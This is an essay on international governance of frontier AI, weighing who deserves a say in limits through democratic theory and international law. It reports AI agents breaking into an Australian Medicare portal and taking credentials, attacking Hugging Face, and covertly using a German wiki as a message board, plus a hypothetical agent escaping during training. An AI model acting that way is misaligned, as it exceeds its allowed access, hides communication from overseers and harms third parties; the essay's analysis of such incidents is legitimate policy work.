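China wants international bodies to deal with AI but has not agreed to slow its own development. At the Security Council on 23 September, it called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that countries should work together more closely on regulation and emergencies and "attach equal importance to development and security".

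That wording leaves little room for a limit that puts security first. China also stayed out of the Finnish–Norwegian call, which did not even ask for a slowdown. It is probably cautious partly because a freeze would preserve the American lead in computing power.

Supporting global governance is different from supporting limits. China can promote common standards, training for developing countries and help in emergencies without giving up any training runs. A government that wants a compute cap would for now get much the same answer from China as from the United States. But China at least accepts that AI is a proper subject for international rules, so it may be easier to negotiate with.

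### Harm that crosses borders

Sovereignty also includes a state's right to be free from interference, and one country's AI can harm another. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read files that were not public. Under Kratsios's division of labour, OpenAI is regulated by Americans' representatives, whom Australians cannot vote for. States also have a general legal duty not to let their territory be used to harm other states.

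Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios, in presenting the American position, did not explain how sovereignty would protect the United States from a disaster that began abroad. Someone in another country might use AI to design a pathogen, or release a cyberthreat that copied and adapted itself. The AI race might also cause a war, since a country about to lose could attack its rival's AI facilities.

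A defender of the American view can reply that every country should protect itself and that courts can deal with the damage. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council some evidence for the first claim. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, the company defended itself with a Chinese AI model. Comparable American tools had tighter safety restrictions that got in the way of the defence, so it helped that the company had a choice of suppliers.

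But the agents had already got in, and Hugging Face is an AI company with far more expertise than most governments. When a large cyberattack hit Moldova this autumn, its president had to ask other countries for tools. Defence against a new disease is even slower because it depends on vaccines and hospital beds. Shettima told the Assembly that no nation, "however formidable its defences", can fully protect itself from dangers beyond its borders. He was talking about terrorism, crime and cyberattacks, but the same is true of AI that can help with any of them.

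Liability law has an advantage over advance regulation because it gives a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes a reason to be careful, without an agency having to predict which models will be dangerous. Liability could work fairly well for a data breach. But a foreign victim would need to prove who caused the harm, find a court that would hear the case and get the judgment enforced. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

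Argentina would weaken liability further. Milei promised "limited liability" to companies that operate with AI agents while his country was debating a bill to create non-human corporations, according to CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026). Limited liability normally means that a company's owners can lose only what they invested. If software ran a company with few assets, someone it harmed in Uruguay might win in court and recover almost nothing. To make liability work across borders, governments would need to negotiate an international agreement on insurance or on enforcing each other's judgments.

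### What would have to be true

The view would be sound if other countries could stop or repair the worst harm that an AI system could do to them. States would then lose little by letting each government regulate as it liked, and would avoid a clumsy global agency. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, described the threat to the Security Council as one that "none can contain alone". If he is right, national defence will not be enough, however poorly the UN might regulate.

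Even if frontier AI is seriously dangerous, an international body might not be needed, because governments might restrain their own developers without an agreement. But they would have to do so while believing, as Trump does, that whoever wins the race wins everything, and they would have to take account of harm to foreigners who cannot vote for them. Milei's offer makes restraint harder, because a developer that dislikes one country's rules could move some of its work to another.

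Any achievable limit might also be worse than none. An agreement that nobody could verify might slow only the honest parties, and a badly designed one could keep India and Nigeria behind for decades. These are good reasons to reject a particular draft, but they would justify rejecting every possible draft only if no design could avoid these faults, and nobody tried to show that in the September speeches.

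Finally, supporters of the view would have to accept it even when another country was ahead in AI. If a Chinese laboratory were about to train a system that American officials considered a threat to the United States, then by the principle Kratsios gave the Security Council, China's government would regulate it on behalf of China's people. The American government would have no standing to demand a limit.

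## Who counts as affected

American officials would surely want a say over a Chinese system that threatened the United States, and Barbados and Pakistan apply the same reasoning to American systems. The all-affected principle would give all three countries a say because decisions about these systems affect their interests.

Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." They illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the earth, giving some places a milder climate and others worse storms. Neither Texas nor the US government stops him, and people abroad have no democratic way to influence him, so foreign governments send spies and one sends soldiers. An AI company could put other countries in much the same position.

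Many scholars credit the political scientist Robert Dahl with the modern version of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could have absurd results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections because the outcome mattered so much to them.

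### Who draws up the list

Before a group can vote on anything, someone has to settle who belongs to it. In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan pointed out that a vote can't settle this, because deciding who could take part in that vote would require another vote, and so on without end.

The same problem would arise in a negotiation over AI. If the United States and China decided which states were affected, they would have made one of the most important decisions before any other state joined. If the UN General Assembly decided, Barbados would have as many votes as India, and Taiwan would have none. In practice, negotiators can stop the regress by starting from an existing list, such as the UN's members. A long list is safer, because a state with little at stake can decline to take part, while a state left off has to persuade others to let it in.

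Who is affected also depends on the decision. A ceiling of 10^24 operations would restrict companies and universities in many countries, while a ceiling of 10^27 would at first restrict only the largest developers. Nobody can say whom the ceiling affects until the negotiators have chosen it, and their choice depends on who they are.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that everyone whom a decision could possibly affect should count as affected. Fung and Gray summarise his conclusion as saying that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. Almost any decision could affect somebody far away, so nearly everyone would have a say in most decisions, wherever they were made.

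Many philosophers take that as a reason to reject the principle, but Goodin (2011) accepts it. He argues in *Democratically Binding* that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who could vote, only on what they could vote about.

His conclusion is hard to accept for a decision about school timetables in Peru, but easier to accept for frontier AI, because some of AI's dangers could reach everyone. It still leaves open how much weight each party's views should get in the negotiations.

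### Weighting a say by the stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their well-being, which includes much more than money. Feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to give someone a stake in it. On this view, equal votes in a national election are a special case, justified because citizens have roughly equal stakes in the result.

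They also prove a small theorem about weighted voting. Suppose people are choosing between options x and y, and I(x) measures how well a person's interests fare under x. That person's vote has weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where f is a function that can give extra importance to gains for the worst off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher total of f(I) across all the voters always wins.

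An example shows why, leaving out the extra importance for the worst off. Suppose a cap on AI would take 2 units of well-being from each of two people and spare a third a loss of 7 units. The cap would lose two to one if their votes counted equally, but win 7 to 4 if the votes were weighted, leaving the three people 3 units better off in total. They would still need to vote, because the weights measure how much the choice matters to each person, not which option each one prefers.

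The weights have to be worked out separately for each pair of options. Barbados has a large stake in whether there are any limits on dangerous systems, but almost none in whether inspectors count chips once or twice a year. This supports giving many states a say over an agreement's purposes and fewer a say over its technical details. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the United States and China would control both.

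Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not think expertise should give anyone extra votes. An engineer may know best how to reach a goal, but that doesn't give them the right to represent other people's interests. Experts should influence decisions by persuading voters. If that is right, American and Chinese officials' better understanding of frontier models is a reason to listen to them carefully, but it doesn't entitle them to decide for others.

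The proposal helps small states less than it first appears to. If the danger is that AI could kill everyone, each person has about as much to lose as any other, so weighting by stake would bring us back to one person, one vote, which would give India about 5,000 times the weight of Barbados.

Weighting is also difficult to apply to negotiations, in which any state can walk away. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (Christiano 2024) uses the example of climate talks. The average Bangladeshi has much more at stake than the average American, so, population aside, proportionality would give Bangladesh more say over an agreement. But the party with the least to lose if talks fail can most easily refuse an offer, so bargaining tends to give the most power to those with the smallest stakes.

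Frontier AI looks like a severe case of this, at least while the American government believes it can do well without an agreement. Christiano's remedies for unequal bargaining between workers and employers suggest that exposed states could bargain together, as workers do in a trade union. They also suggest that these states could ask for help that would make them less desperate for a deal, such as the defensive tools Moldova requested when it was under cyberattack.

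Someone would still have to measure the stakes, and every government would have a reason to exaggerate its own. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca. Everyone would get the same total voting power and could choose how to divide it between decisions. Barbados might save its votes for the rules on reporting incidents and use none on the rules for chip inspections. Nobody would need to measure its stakes, but a government with few technical staff might not recognise which decisions mattered most to it.

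### Being bound by a rule

The all-subjected principle is narrower and gives people a say in a decision only if it binds them. It rests on the idea that a government that forces people to obey owes them some control over the rules. Harm alone creates a different kind of claim. If a careless driver injures you, you are entitled to compensation and safer roads, but not to a vote in the driver's household.

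The philosopher Nancy Fraser prefers this principle partly because everything affects everyone to some degree. She applies it to any body that governs people's lives, including international organisations such as the World Trade Organization. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh reasons similarly about borders. He thinks a state that keeps foreigners out by force is coercing them, and so owes them a part in deciding its border policy.

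The two principles give very different answers about who should have a say in a halt on frontier AI. If the United States and China agreed to a halt that bound only themselves, the all-subjected principle would give nobody else a say, even though a badly designed halt would endanger everyone. If they reached no agreement, no new rule would bind anybody, so people in other countries would have no claim under this principle even as the danger grew. This is a serious weakness, because leaving development alone is also a choice. Under this principle, the founders of a treaty could also decide who was entitled to a say by choosing whom to bind.

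But the principle that everyone bound by a law should have a say in it would give many foreigners a vote. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states already claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for offences such as terrorism and counterfeiting the state's currency. The MIRI draft would allow strikes on data centres in countries that had never signed it, so those countries would seem to be subject to the treaty too. The EU's AI Act also binds American developers, so Europeans who rely on this principle would have to give those Americans some say in EU lawmaking.

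The order that the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June affected foreign users without binding them. It told Anthropic what to do and required nothing of those users, but they lost access to two models.

People who must obey a rule have good reason to want control over it, while people in danger mainly want the danger reduced and may care less about who reduces it. This is a reason to ask for each state's consent to its own obligations and to give a voice to states that would have no obligations but could be harmed. Fung and Gray mention forms of voice such as the right to speak in a council and, as a weaker protection, a duty on decision-makers to examine how their choices affect other people.

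### Harm that has already happened

In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was probably the first time an AI agent had hacked a government website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen any patient's records.

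The effects at other Australian agencies were milder. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that its agents retrieved configuration data and survey statistics from a health agency in Victoria, and configuration data and logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. The material they downloaded from a national health institute seems to have been public already.

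The slow warning also angered the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the agency in charge of Medicare until 10 September, when it wrote to an email address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. OpenAI said in the email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but contradicted this in its later account.

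OpenAI's agents got into a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its systems, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Hugging Face is based in New York, but its users are all over the world, so an accident involving two American companies made work for people in many countries.

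These harms are modest. The victims have a strong claim to prompt warning, a full explanation and perhaps compensation, and Australia has useful experience to bring to any talks on reporting incidents. It is less clear that a breach of a statistics portal should give Australia a vote on how much computing power a Chinese company may use.

Past harm is also an unreliable way to choose participants, because many victims don't know they are victims. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was using about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search its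 records for more incidents.

A small state could hardly carry out a search like that, even if OpenAI gave it the records. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company also kept quiet for weeks about a German wiki that its agents had taken over as a message board. If states had to prove harm before taking part, those with the weakest defences would probably find it hardest, and the companies whose products had caused the harm would hold much of the evidence.

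Australia is acting without waiting for an international agreement. The government has accepted recommendations to make AI companies report such incidents immediately and to create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. This should help with breaches like the one in June, but no Australian regulator could stop a pathogen designed elsewhere with the help of AI.

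### Harm that might happen

A risk can matter a great deal even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a year of unrestricted development carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. Expected deaths would be about 280 in Barbados and 340,000 in the United States. Each Barbadian would face the same risk as each American, though only Americans can vote for the government that regulates most of the leading developers.

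People disagree enormously about how likely an existential catastrophe is. If Trump were right that the existential threat is a hoax, Barbados would have no claim on this ground. It therefore matters who decides which states are affected, because a government that denies the danger also denies that others have a right to discuss it. A state should not have to convince others of the danger before it may join the discussion. This supports a generous rule about who may speak, even if the negotiators later decide that some fears were unfounded.

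Ordinary economic loss gives a weaker claim. When one factory undercuts another, few people think the losing factory's owners should have had a vote on the winner's investment plans. If any loss of income counted, every exporter could demand a place in the talks. Some versions of the all-affected principle avoid this by counting only fundamental interests. A country could meet that test if AI were about to eliminate its main source of jobs, but a software company that had lost a few customers could not.

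People who could be harmed by limits on AI also count as affected. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could increase sub-Saharan Africa's economic output by about 4 per cent over the next decade under the right circumstances, according to The Straits Times. The World Bank thinks developing countries could fit a century of development into a decade if they act quickly on power, internet connections and skills. A limit that delayed such gains for long would lead to deaths as well as lost income, because poorer countries have worse hospitals.

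How much they would lose depends on the limit. A ban on exporting AI services to countries outside a treaty could harm them far more than a cap on new training runs, which would leave current models in use. Even a sensible safeguard can hinder legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when American models' safety filters blocked its analysis of the attack.

The all-affected principle does not automatically favour stricter limits. It gives a say to Congolese people who fear an engineered epidemic and to those, possibly the same people, who want cheap medical advice from a better model.

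### Whether supplying minerals is enough

A country that supplies an input, as the Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies cobalt, could base a claim to take part on several grounds, but none is very strong.

Leverage is the most direct basis for a claim to take part, though cobalt gives the Congo little leverage over AI. Tantalum is a better example, since manufacturers use it in small components found in many electronic devices, and the Congo is one of the largest producers. But leverage only explains why others might have to listen to a state, and a claim based on it would end if buyers found another supplier.

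A supplier might also argue that it deserves a say in decisions about what it helped to make. This has some appeal, but by the same reasoning Chile would get a say for its copper, and so would whoever supplied the gas for a data centre's power station. A fair price, safe mines and a share of the profits seem a better way to give suppliers what they are owed.

Finally, limits on AI could affect a country economically by reducing demand for what it sells. For the Congo, the loss from a cap on frontier training would probably be small, because demand for cobalt depends much more on electric cars and phones. Its strongest claim is that its more than 100 million people could suffer badly in an AI disaster and could also gain a great deal from AI.

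### Five countries and four tests

Who gets a seat depends heavily on which test is used. The table ranks five countries, with 1 for the strongest claim, and the ranks are rough judgements. Exposure here means how badly an average resident would probably fare in the same disaster, such as an epidemic. The last column assumes all five had joined a treaty like the MIRI draft.

| | Capability | Control of inputs | Exposure to harm | Being bound |
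|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 2–3 | 2 | 3–4 | 2 |
| Australia | 2–3 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3 |
| DR Congo | 4–5 | 3–4 | 1 | 4–5 |
| Barbados | 4–5 | 5 | 2 | 4–5 |

Suppose only two of the five countries could take part. If seats were assigned by capability, the United States would get one, and it would hardly matter whether the Netherlands or Australia got the other, because neither could train a frontier system soon. If they were assigned by control of inputs, the United States and the Netherlands, home to the chipmaking machine manufacturer ASML, would get them. If they were assigned by exposure, they would go to the Congo and Barbados.

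If being bound by the treaty made a country affected, the United States and the Netherlands would count again. All five countries would have the same duties on paper, but American developers would have to stop their largest training runs and the Dutch company ASML would need permission for its sales, while Barbados would give up something it couldn't do anyway. If the treaty bound only the United States and China, the United States would be the only one of the five with a claim to take part.

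Australia does poorly on all these tests, although an AI agent has already broken into one of its government systems. It would rank near the top on a test based on harm already suffered.

The exposure column also depends on the kind of disaster. The Congo comes first for an epidemic because its health system is so weak. In a cyberattack Barbados might suffer more, since its economy depends heavily on tourism and electronic payments, while many Congolese people are still offline. If the test counted people instead of measuring how vulnerable each of them was, the United States would come first again, because it has about two thirds of the five countries' roughly 500 million inhabitants.

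Choosing participants by a single column would be a mistake. A conference of the Congo and Barbados could describe the danger but couldn't stop a training run. A conference of the United States and the Netherlands could slow development considerably, but it might agree on a limit that protected American companies and did little for the Congo. Negotiators could instead admit all five countries and give them different powers. The United States and the Netherlands would need to consent to the restrictions they had to carry out, and all five could have a say in what the agreement should prevent.

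### Whether governments speak for the people affected

The table treats each country as if it had one set of interests, but individual people get ill or lose their jobs. Christiano thinks a state's stake has to come from the stakes of its members, and that adding these together may be acceptable for countries of different sizes. This doesn't settle who should represent the combined stakes.

Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," according to The Business Times. He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape those decisions, but many UN members do not have governments that are accountable to their people. A ruler who wants to use AI to monitor the opposition may well claim to be defending national sovereignty, while the people being monitored would prefer strict limits on surveillance.

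Elected governments can fail their people too. A catastrophe would also harm Americans, many of whom probably disagree with their president about the risk. If so, foreign governments asking for limits might represent those Americans' interests better than their own delegation does, though Americans didn't elect them.

Admitting only democracies would leave more than a billion people in China without a representative because of a system of government they can't vote out. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest a more useful approach for people who cannot represent themselves, which is to give each person's share of power to whoever is most likely to take proper account of that person's interests. By this standard, even an authoritarian government may be a tolerable representative on epidemics, since it has little to gain from them, but it is a very poor one on surveillance.

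The negotiators could therefore trust governments more on some subjects than on others. They could also let people report harm to whatever body the agreement creates, without going through their government. In Australia, a democracy with competent officials, news of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from one agency to the prime minister. A less open government might never pass such news on.

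### People who are not yet born

Frontier AI could affect people for centuries, and most of them aren't alive to take part in negotiations. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that everyone's interests, including those of future generations, should have effective representation in proportion to their stakes. They would entrust the representation of future generations to the whole electorate rather than to a special group such as parents.

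Giving each living person an equal amount of power on behalf of future people makes the weights more equal. If two people have stakes of 1 and 9, they hold 10 and 90 per cent of the power. If each also receives 100 units on behalf of future people, their totals become 101 and 109, or about 48 and 52 per cent. The more the future matters, the closer the arrangement comes to one person, one vote. That weakens the case for giving anyone alive today extra power because they are exposed to harm or could lose money from a cap.

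In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that we can affect people who live several generations from now, and concludes that the principle does not require us to involve them. A well-known argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit supports a similar conclusion. Large decisions change who meets whom and therefore who is born. If a compute cap led to a different set of people being alive in 2150, none of them could complain that the cap had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

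Parfit thought we could still act wrongly towards the future, even if no particular person had grounds for complaint. A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI would be terrible for whoever lived under it. Human extinction caused by AI would not be acceptable just because nobody would be left to complain that we hadn't consulted them. The lack of a particular person with a complaint is a reason to give up the idea that future people should have seats in the negotiations, but we may still owe them some caution.

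The most practical form of caution is to prefer decisions that later generations can reverse. A compute cap that expires unless governments renew it leaves later generations free to choose differently, whereas nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model once they are published. A halt lasting decades would be partly reversible, since a later government could end it but could not give back the medical treatments people had gone without in the meantime.

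## Whether international law gives affected states a right to take part

A state can have a good moral claim to a say in limits on frontier AI, but international law gives no state a general right to be invited when others negotiate a treaty, however badly the treaty's subject could affect it. Affected states do have some weaker rights, mainly to be warned, to ask for consultations and sometimes to speak. Most of these rights come from disputes over rivers, smoke and the sea, and lawyers disagree about how far they extend to AI.

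### What a treaty can do to outsiders

Any group of states can make a treaty among themselves. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the basic rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. A non-party must accept an obligation expressly and in writing (article 35), but it is presumed to agree to a right the parties intend to give it unless it indicates otherwise (article 36). Under article 37, the parties cannot later revoke that right without the non-party's consent if they originally intended to require that consent.

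If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling of 10^24 operations, a company in Brazil could lawfully ignore it because Brazil had not joined the agreement. The two governments could also promise to warn every country about serious AI accidents, and Kenya could acquire a right to those warnings without signing anything. Kenya would want the agreement to bar the two governments from withdrawing the promise later.

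The MIRI draft treaty would let its members strike data centres in non-party states, which conflicts with article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation, and the treaty's members cannot waive that protection on a non-party's behalf. An attacker would have to argue that training a dangerous model amounts to an armed attack, and most governments would probably reject that today. Refusing to sell chips to a non-party is much easier to defend, although trade agreements can restrict it.

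When governments drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Soviet-bloc countries and several others wanted an article giving every state the right to take part in treaties of general interest. The conference voted it down, partly because Western governments did not want to admit East Germany, which they did not recognise. Under article 15, a state can join a treaty later only if the treaty allows it or the states that made the treaty agree. So two governments could write an AI treaty and lawfully keep all other states out of it.

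### The duty to warn and consult

In the 1950s France wanted to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, to generate electricity. The water normally flowed into Spain, and France planned to return the same amount further downstream. Spain argued that France needed its agreement first. In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), an arbitral tribunal ruled that France had to consult Spain in good faith and take its interests into account, but did not need its agreement. The two governments later concluded an agreement on the use of the lake (*Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*), so Spain's right to be consulted had some value even without a veto.

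Argentina won less in a similar dispute. In 2005 Uruguay authorised a huge pulp mill on the river between the two countries over Argentina's strenuous objections, and the mill had been running since November 2007 by the time the International Court of Justice ruled (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to cooperate with Argentina while planning the project, but not its duties to protect the river. The court treated its finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed open.

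The judges did recognise a general duty to assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that may cause serious harm across a border. The fullest account of what should follow such an assessment is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its procedure has four main steps:

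1. The government of the country where the activity takes place requires permission for it in advance, and first obtains an assessment of the possible harm abroad.
2. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government notifies the states likely to suffer it and sends them the technical information. It then waits up to six months for their reply before deciding.
3. Any of the states can ask for consultations, in which they look for safeguards that balance their interests fairly.
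4. If they cannot agree, the activity may go ahead, but the government must still take the other states' interests into account.

The Commission ruled out a veto because it would let one country block projects that matter to another's economy. But it wanted exposed states to help design the safeguards and, where appropriate, help carry them out. One of its reasons was that the exposed state may know best which features of an activity would hurt it most, which resembles the case for listening to Tonga about AI safeguards in Tongan.

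A state that has received no notice can start the process itself under article 11 if it has reasonable grounds for concern and documents them. The other state must then either notify it properly or explain why it need not. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the two states must consult. During the talks, the first state can ask for extra precautions and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the activity.

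The General Assembly only took note of the articles, according to a history published by the United Nations, and governments have never turned them into a treaty or other binding text. The six-month wait and the suspension are therefore recommendations. But the underlying duties to assess serious environmental risks, and to notify and consult other states about them where necessary, are customary law and bind the United States and China like all other states.

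### A training run as a hazardous activity

Some of this law fits frontier AI well. The International Law Commission counted both a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of lesser but still significant harm as sufficient risk. It judged risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government could not escape its duties just by calling the danger a hoax. After this summer's break-ins by AI agents, a government would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen another one.

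Article 1 fits frontier AI least well, because it covers only harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission added this condition to exclude harm from economic and social policies, so a country that lost jobs to foreign AI could not rely on the articles. In the commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in a war.

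By that reasoning, a terrorist's use of a published model to design a pathogen would probably fall outside the articles. An agent that escaped during training is closer to an accidental explosion, but it would do its damage through networks, and it is debatable whether that counts as physical. Environmental harm from data centres fits the articles more easily. A preprint, *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers via Transboundary Harm*, uses data on 247 AI projects to connect their carbon emissions and water demand with this body of law. But few of the governments asking for limits on frontier AI are mainly worried about environmental harm.

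Even if the articles applied, their procedure would be awkward. France had one neighbour to notify about Lake Lanoux, whereas a frontier model could harm almost any country. The Commission suggested that governments could share information through an international organisation when many states are involved, and one of the UN's new AI bodies could perhaps do this. Companies might also have newer models ready before the six months were up.

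Timing is also a difficulty, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas a dam's effects are fairly predictable from its plans. The duty of prevention continues throughout an activity, so one notice before training would not be enough. A government would also have to reassess the risk when tests revealed a dangerous ability, and again before the company released the model or started using it internally. Article 14 lets a government withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but it would still have to share as much as it could, such as a general description of the danger.

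Suppose Barbados heard that an American company was about to train a much larger model. Under the Commission's procedure, it could send the US government a documented request, perhaps based on the UN panel's brief about escaped agents, and ask for a reasoned answer. This would give a country with no AI industry real standing on the safeguards for that one project, but no part in deciding how large a model anyone may train.

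### Wider duties of care

Under an older rule, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, whether or not those acts have physical consequences. The International Court of Justice stated this rule in the Corfu Channel case in 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and 44 sailors died. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning.

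Lawyers have since tried to apply this principle to cyberattacks, and some now apply it to AI. An analysis in Just Security says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed on their territory. In 2025, the International Law Commission took up the general duty of care, known as due diligence. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* says that the commission's special rapporteur on the topic, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged in her first report in April 2026 that the law lacks clarity.

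OpenAI was slow to warn about the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, but the duty to warn falls on the American government, which may not have known about it. Australia would have a better legal argument if it complained that the United States had no adequate system for finding out. Due diligence includes supervising hazardous activities, so a government cannot leave companies unsupervised and then plead ignorance.

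*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives an obligation to regulate AI from the right to life in human rights law. Human rights bodies already expect governments to protect people against natural disasters, life-threatening diseases and environmental damage. The article argues that a country must deal with threats to life, including those from AI, that begin within its borders and materialise in another country.

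This reasoning avoids the argument about physical consequences and fits an engineered epidemic well. But China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights without ratifying it, and the United States has long denied that the covenant protects people outside American territory. The reasoning also leads to a duty to regulate, which a government could fulfil by passing good laws at home without consulting anyone abroad.

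### The climate opinion of 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change, after a campaign led by Vanuatu. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and courts take them seriously as statements of the law. Several of this opinion's conclusions would help exposed states if they also applied to AI.

The judges held that the duty to prevent harm covers harm to the climate, to which every country contributes, rejecting the argument that it applies only to direct damage across a border, such as smoke from a factory. A government can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies, even though the companies' acts are not acts of the state. If that applied to AI, the United States would be accountable for its supervision of OpenAI, and Australia would not need to prove that the US government was involved with the agent.

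The duty to cooperate comes closest to a right to take part in negotiations. States do not have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action. A country may stay out of the climate treaties, but if it does not cooperate in an equivalent way, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies satisfy customary law. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer state to stay out of an agreement without cooperating in some other way.

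The International Court of Justice limited its answer to the environment, however, and some of its reasons do not transfer easily to AI. It described the climate as a resource that all states share, whereas frontier AI belongs to a few companies and other countries share mostly the danger. The judges also relied on scientific reports that had put the risk of serious climate harm beyond dispute. No comparable agreement exists about AI, and the UN's AI panel is only a year old.

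The judges also thought that uncoordinated efforts by individual states might achieve nothing meaningful, which is the usual argument for an AI treaty. They accepted precaution too, so plausible signs of serious danger can be enough to require action before scientists are certain. A court could reasonably build a duty to cooperate on AI from these elements, but none has done so yet.

Even in climate law, the most exposed countries do not get stronger rights than others. The General Assembly had asked specifically about small islands and other specially affected states. The judges recognised that these states face greater harm, but held that they are in principle entitled to the same remedies as any other injured state.

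### Speaking at the Security Council

The UN Charter contains the clearest legal link between being affected and taking part. Article 31 allows a UN member that is not on the Security Council to join the Council's discussion of a question, without a vote, whenever the Council considers that the member's interests are "specially affected". Invitations are a procedural matter, so permanent members cannot veto them. The Council now usually agrees when a state asks to speak.

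If the Council held another meeting on the risks of frontier AI, Barbados could ask to take part and would probably be allowed to. It could then put its case to the American and Chinese ambassadors in public. But members negotiate most resolutions in private beforehand, and article 31 does not give outsiders a place in those talks. It also does not apply to talks outside the Council, such as those between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen.

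The Council's rules also let it invite individuals with useful expertise to speak, as Amodei and Altman did in September without representing any state. A government speaking under article 31 may therefore have no more formal power there than the head of a company, even if its whole population is at risk.

Under Article 44 of the Charter, if the Council wants to use the armed forces of a country that is not a Council member, that country may take part in the decisions about how to use them. The drafters gave a share in the decision to states that would have to send soldiers, but let states that the outcome might harm join only the discussion. Article 44 has never been used, because it depends on agreements to supply forces and no state has made one. But it suggests a precedent for giving the Netherlands a vote on export restrictions that a Dutch company would have to carry out.

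### Whose practice makes custom

A treaty rule can bind states that are not party to the treaty if it becomes customary law. The leading case concerned the North Sea bed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to draw their boundaries with West Germany by equidistance, so that every point on the line would be equally far from both coasts. This would have given West Germany a small share because its coast curves inwards. The method was in a 1958 convention that West Germany had not ratified, but Denmark and the Netherlands argued that it had become binding custom.

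The International Court of Justice (1969) disagreed. It accepted that a treaty rule can become custom quite quickly if participation is very widespread and representative and includes the states "whose interests were specially affected". State practice must also be extensive and almost uniform, and states must follow it because they think the law requires it. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance. More than half of the states involved had joined the convention or soon would, so they were probably applying the convention, and nothing showed that the rest felt legally bound to use equidistance.

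If thirty middle powers made a treaty requiring tests of frontier models, they could not easily claim ten years later that it bound the United States as customary law. The United States hosts most of the leading developers, so its interests are specially affected on almost any definition. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming can also usually avoid being bound by it, and Trump objected in his speech to the General Assembly.

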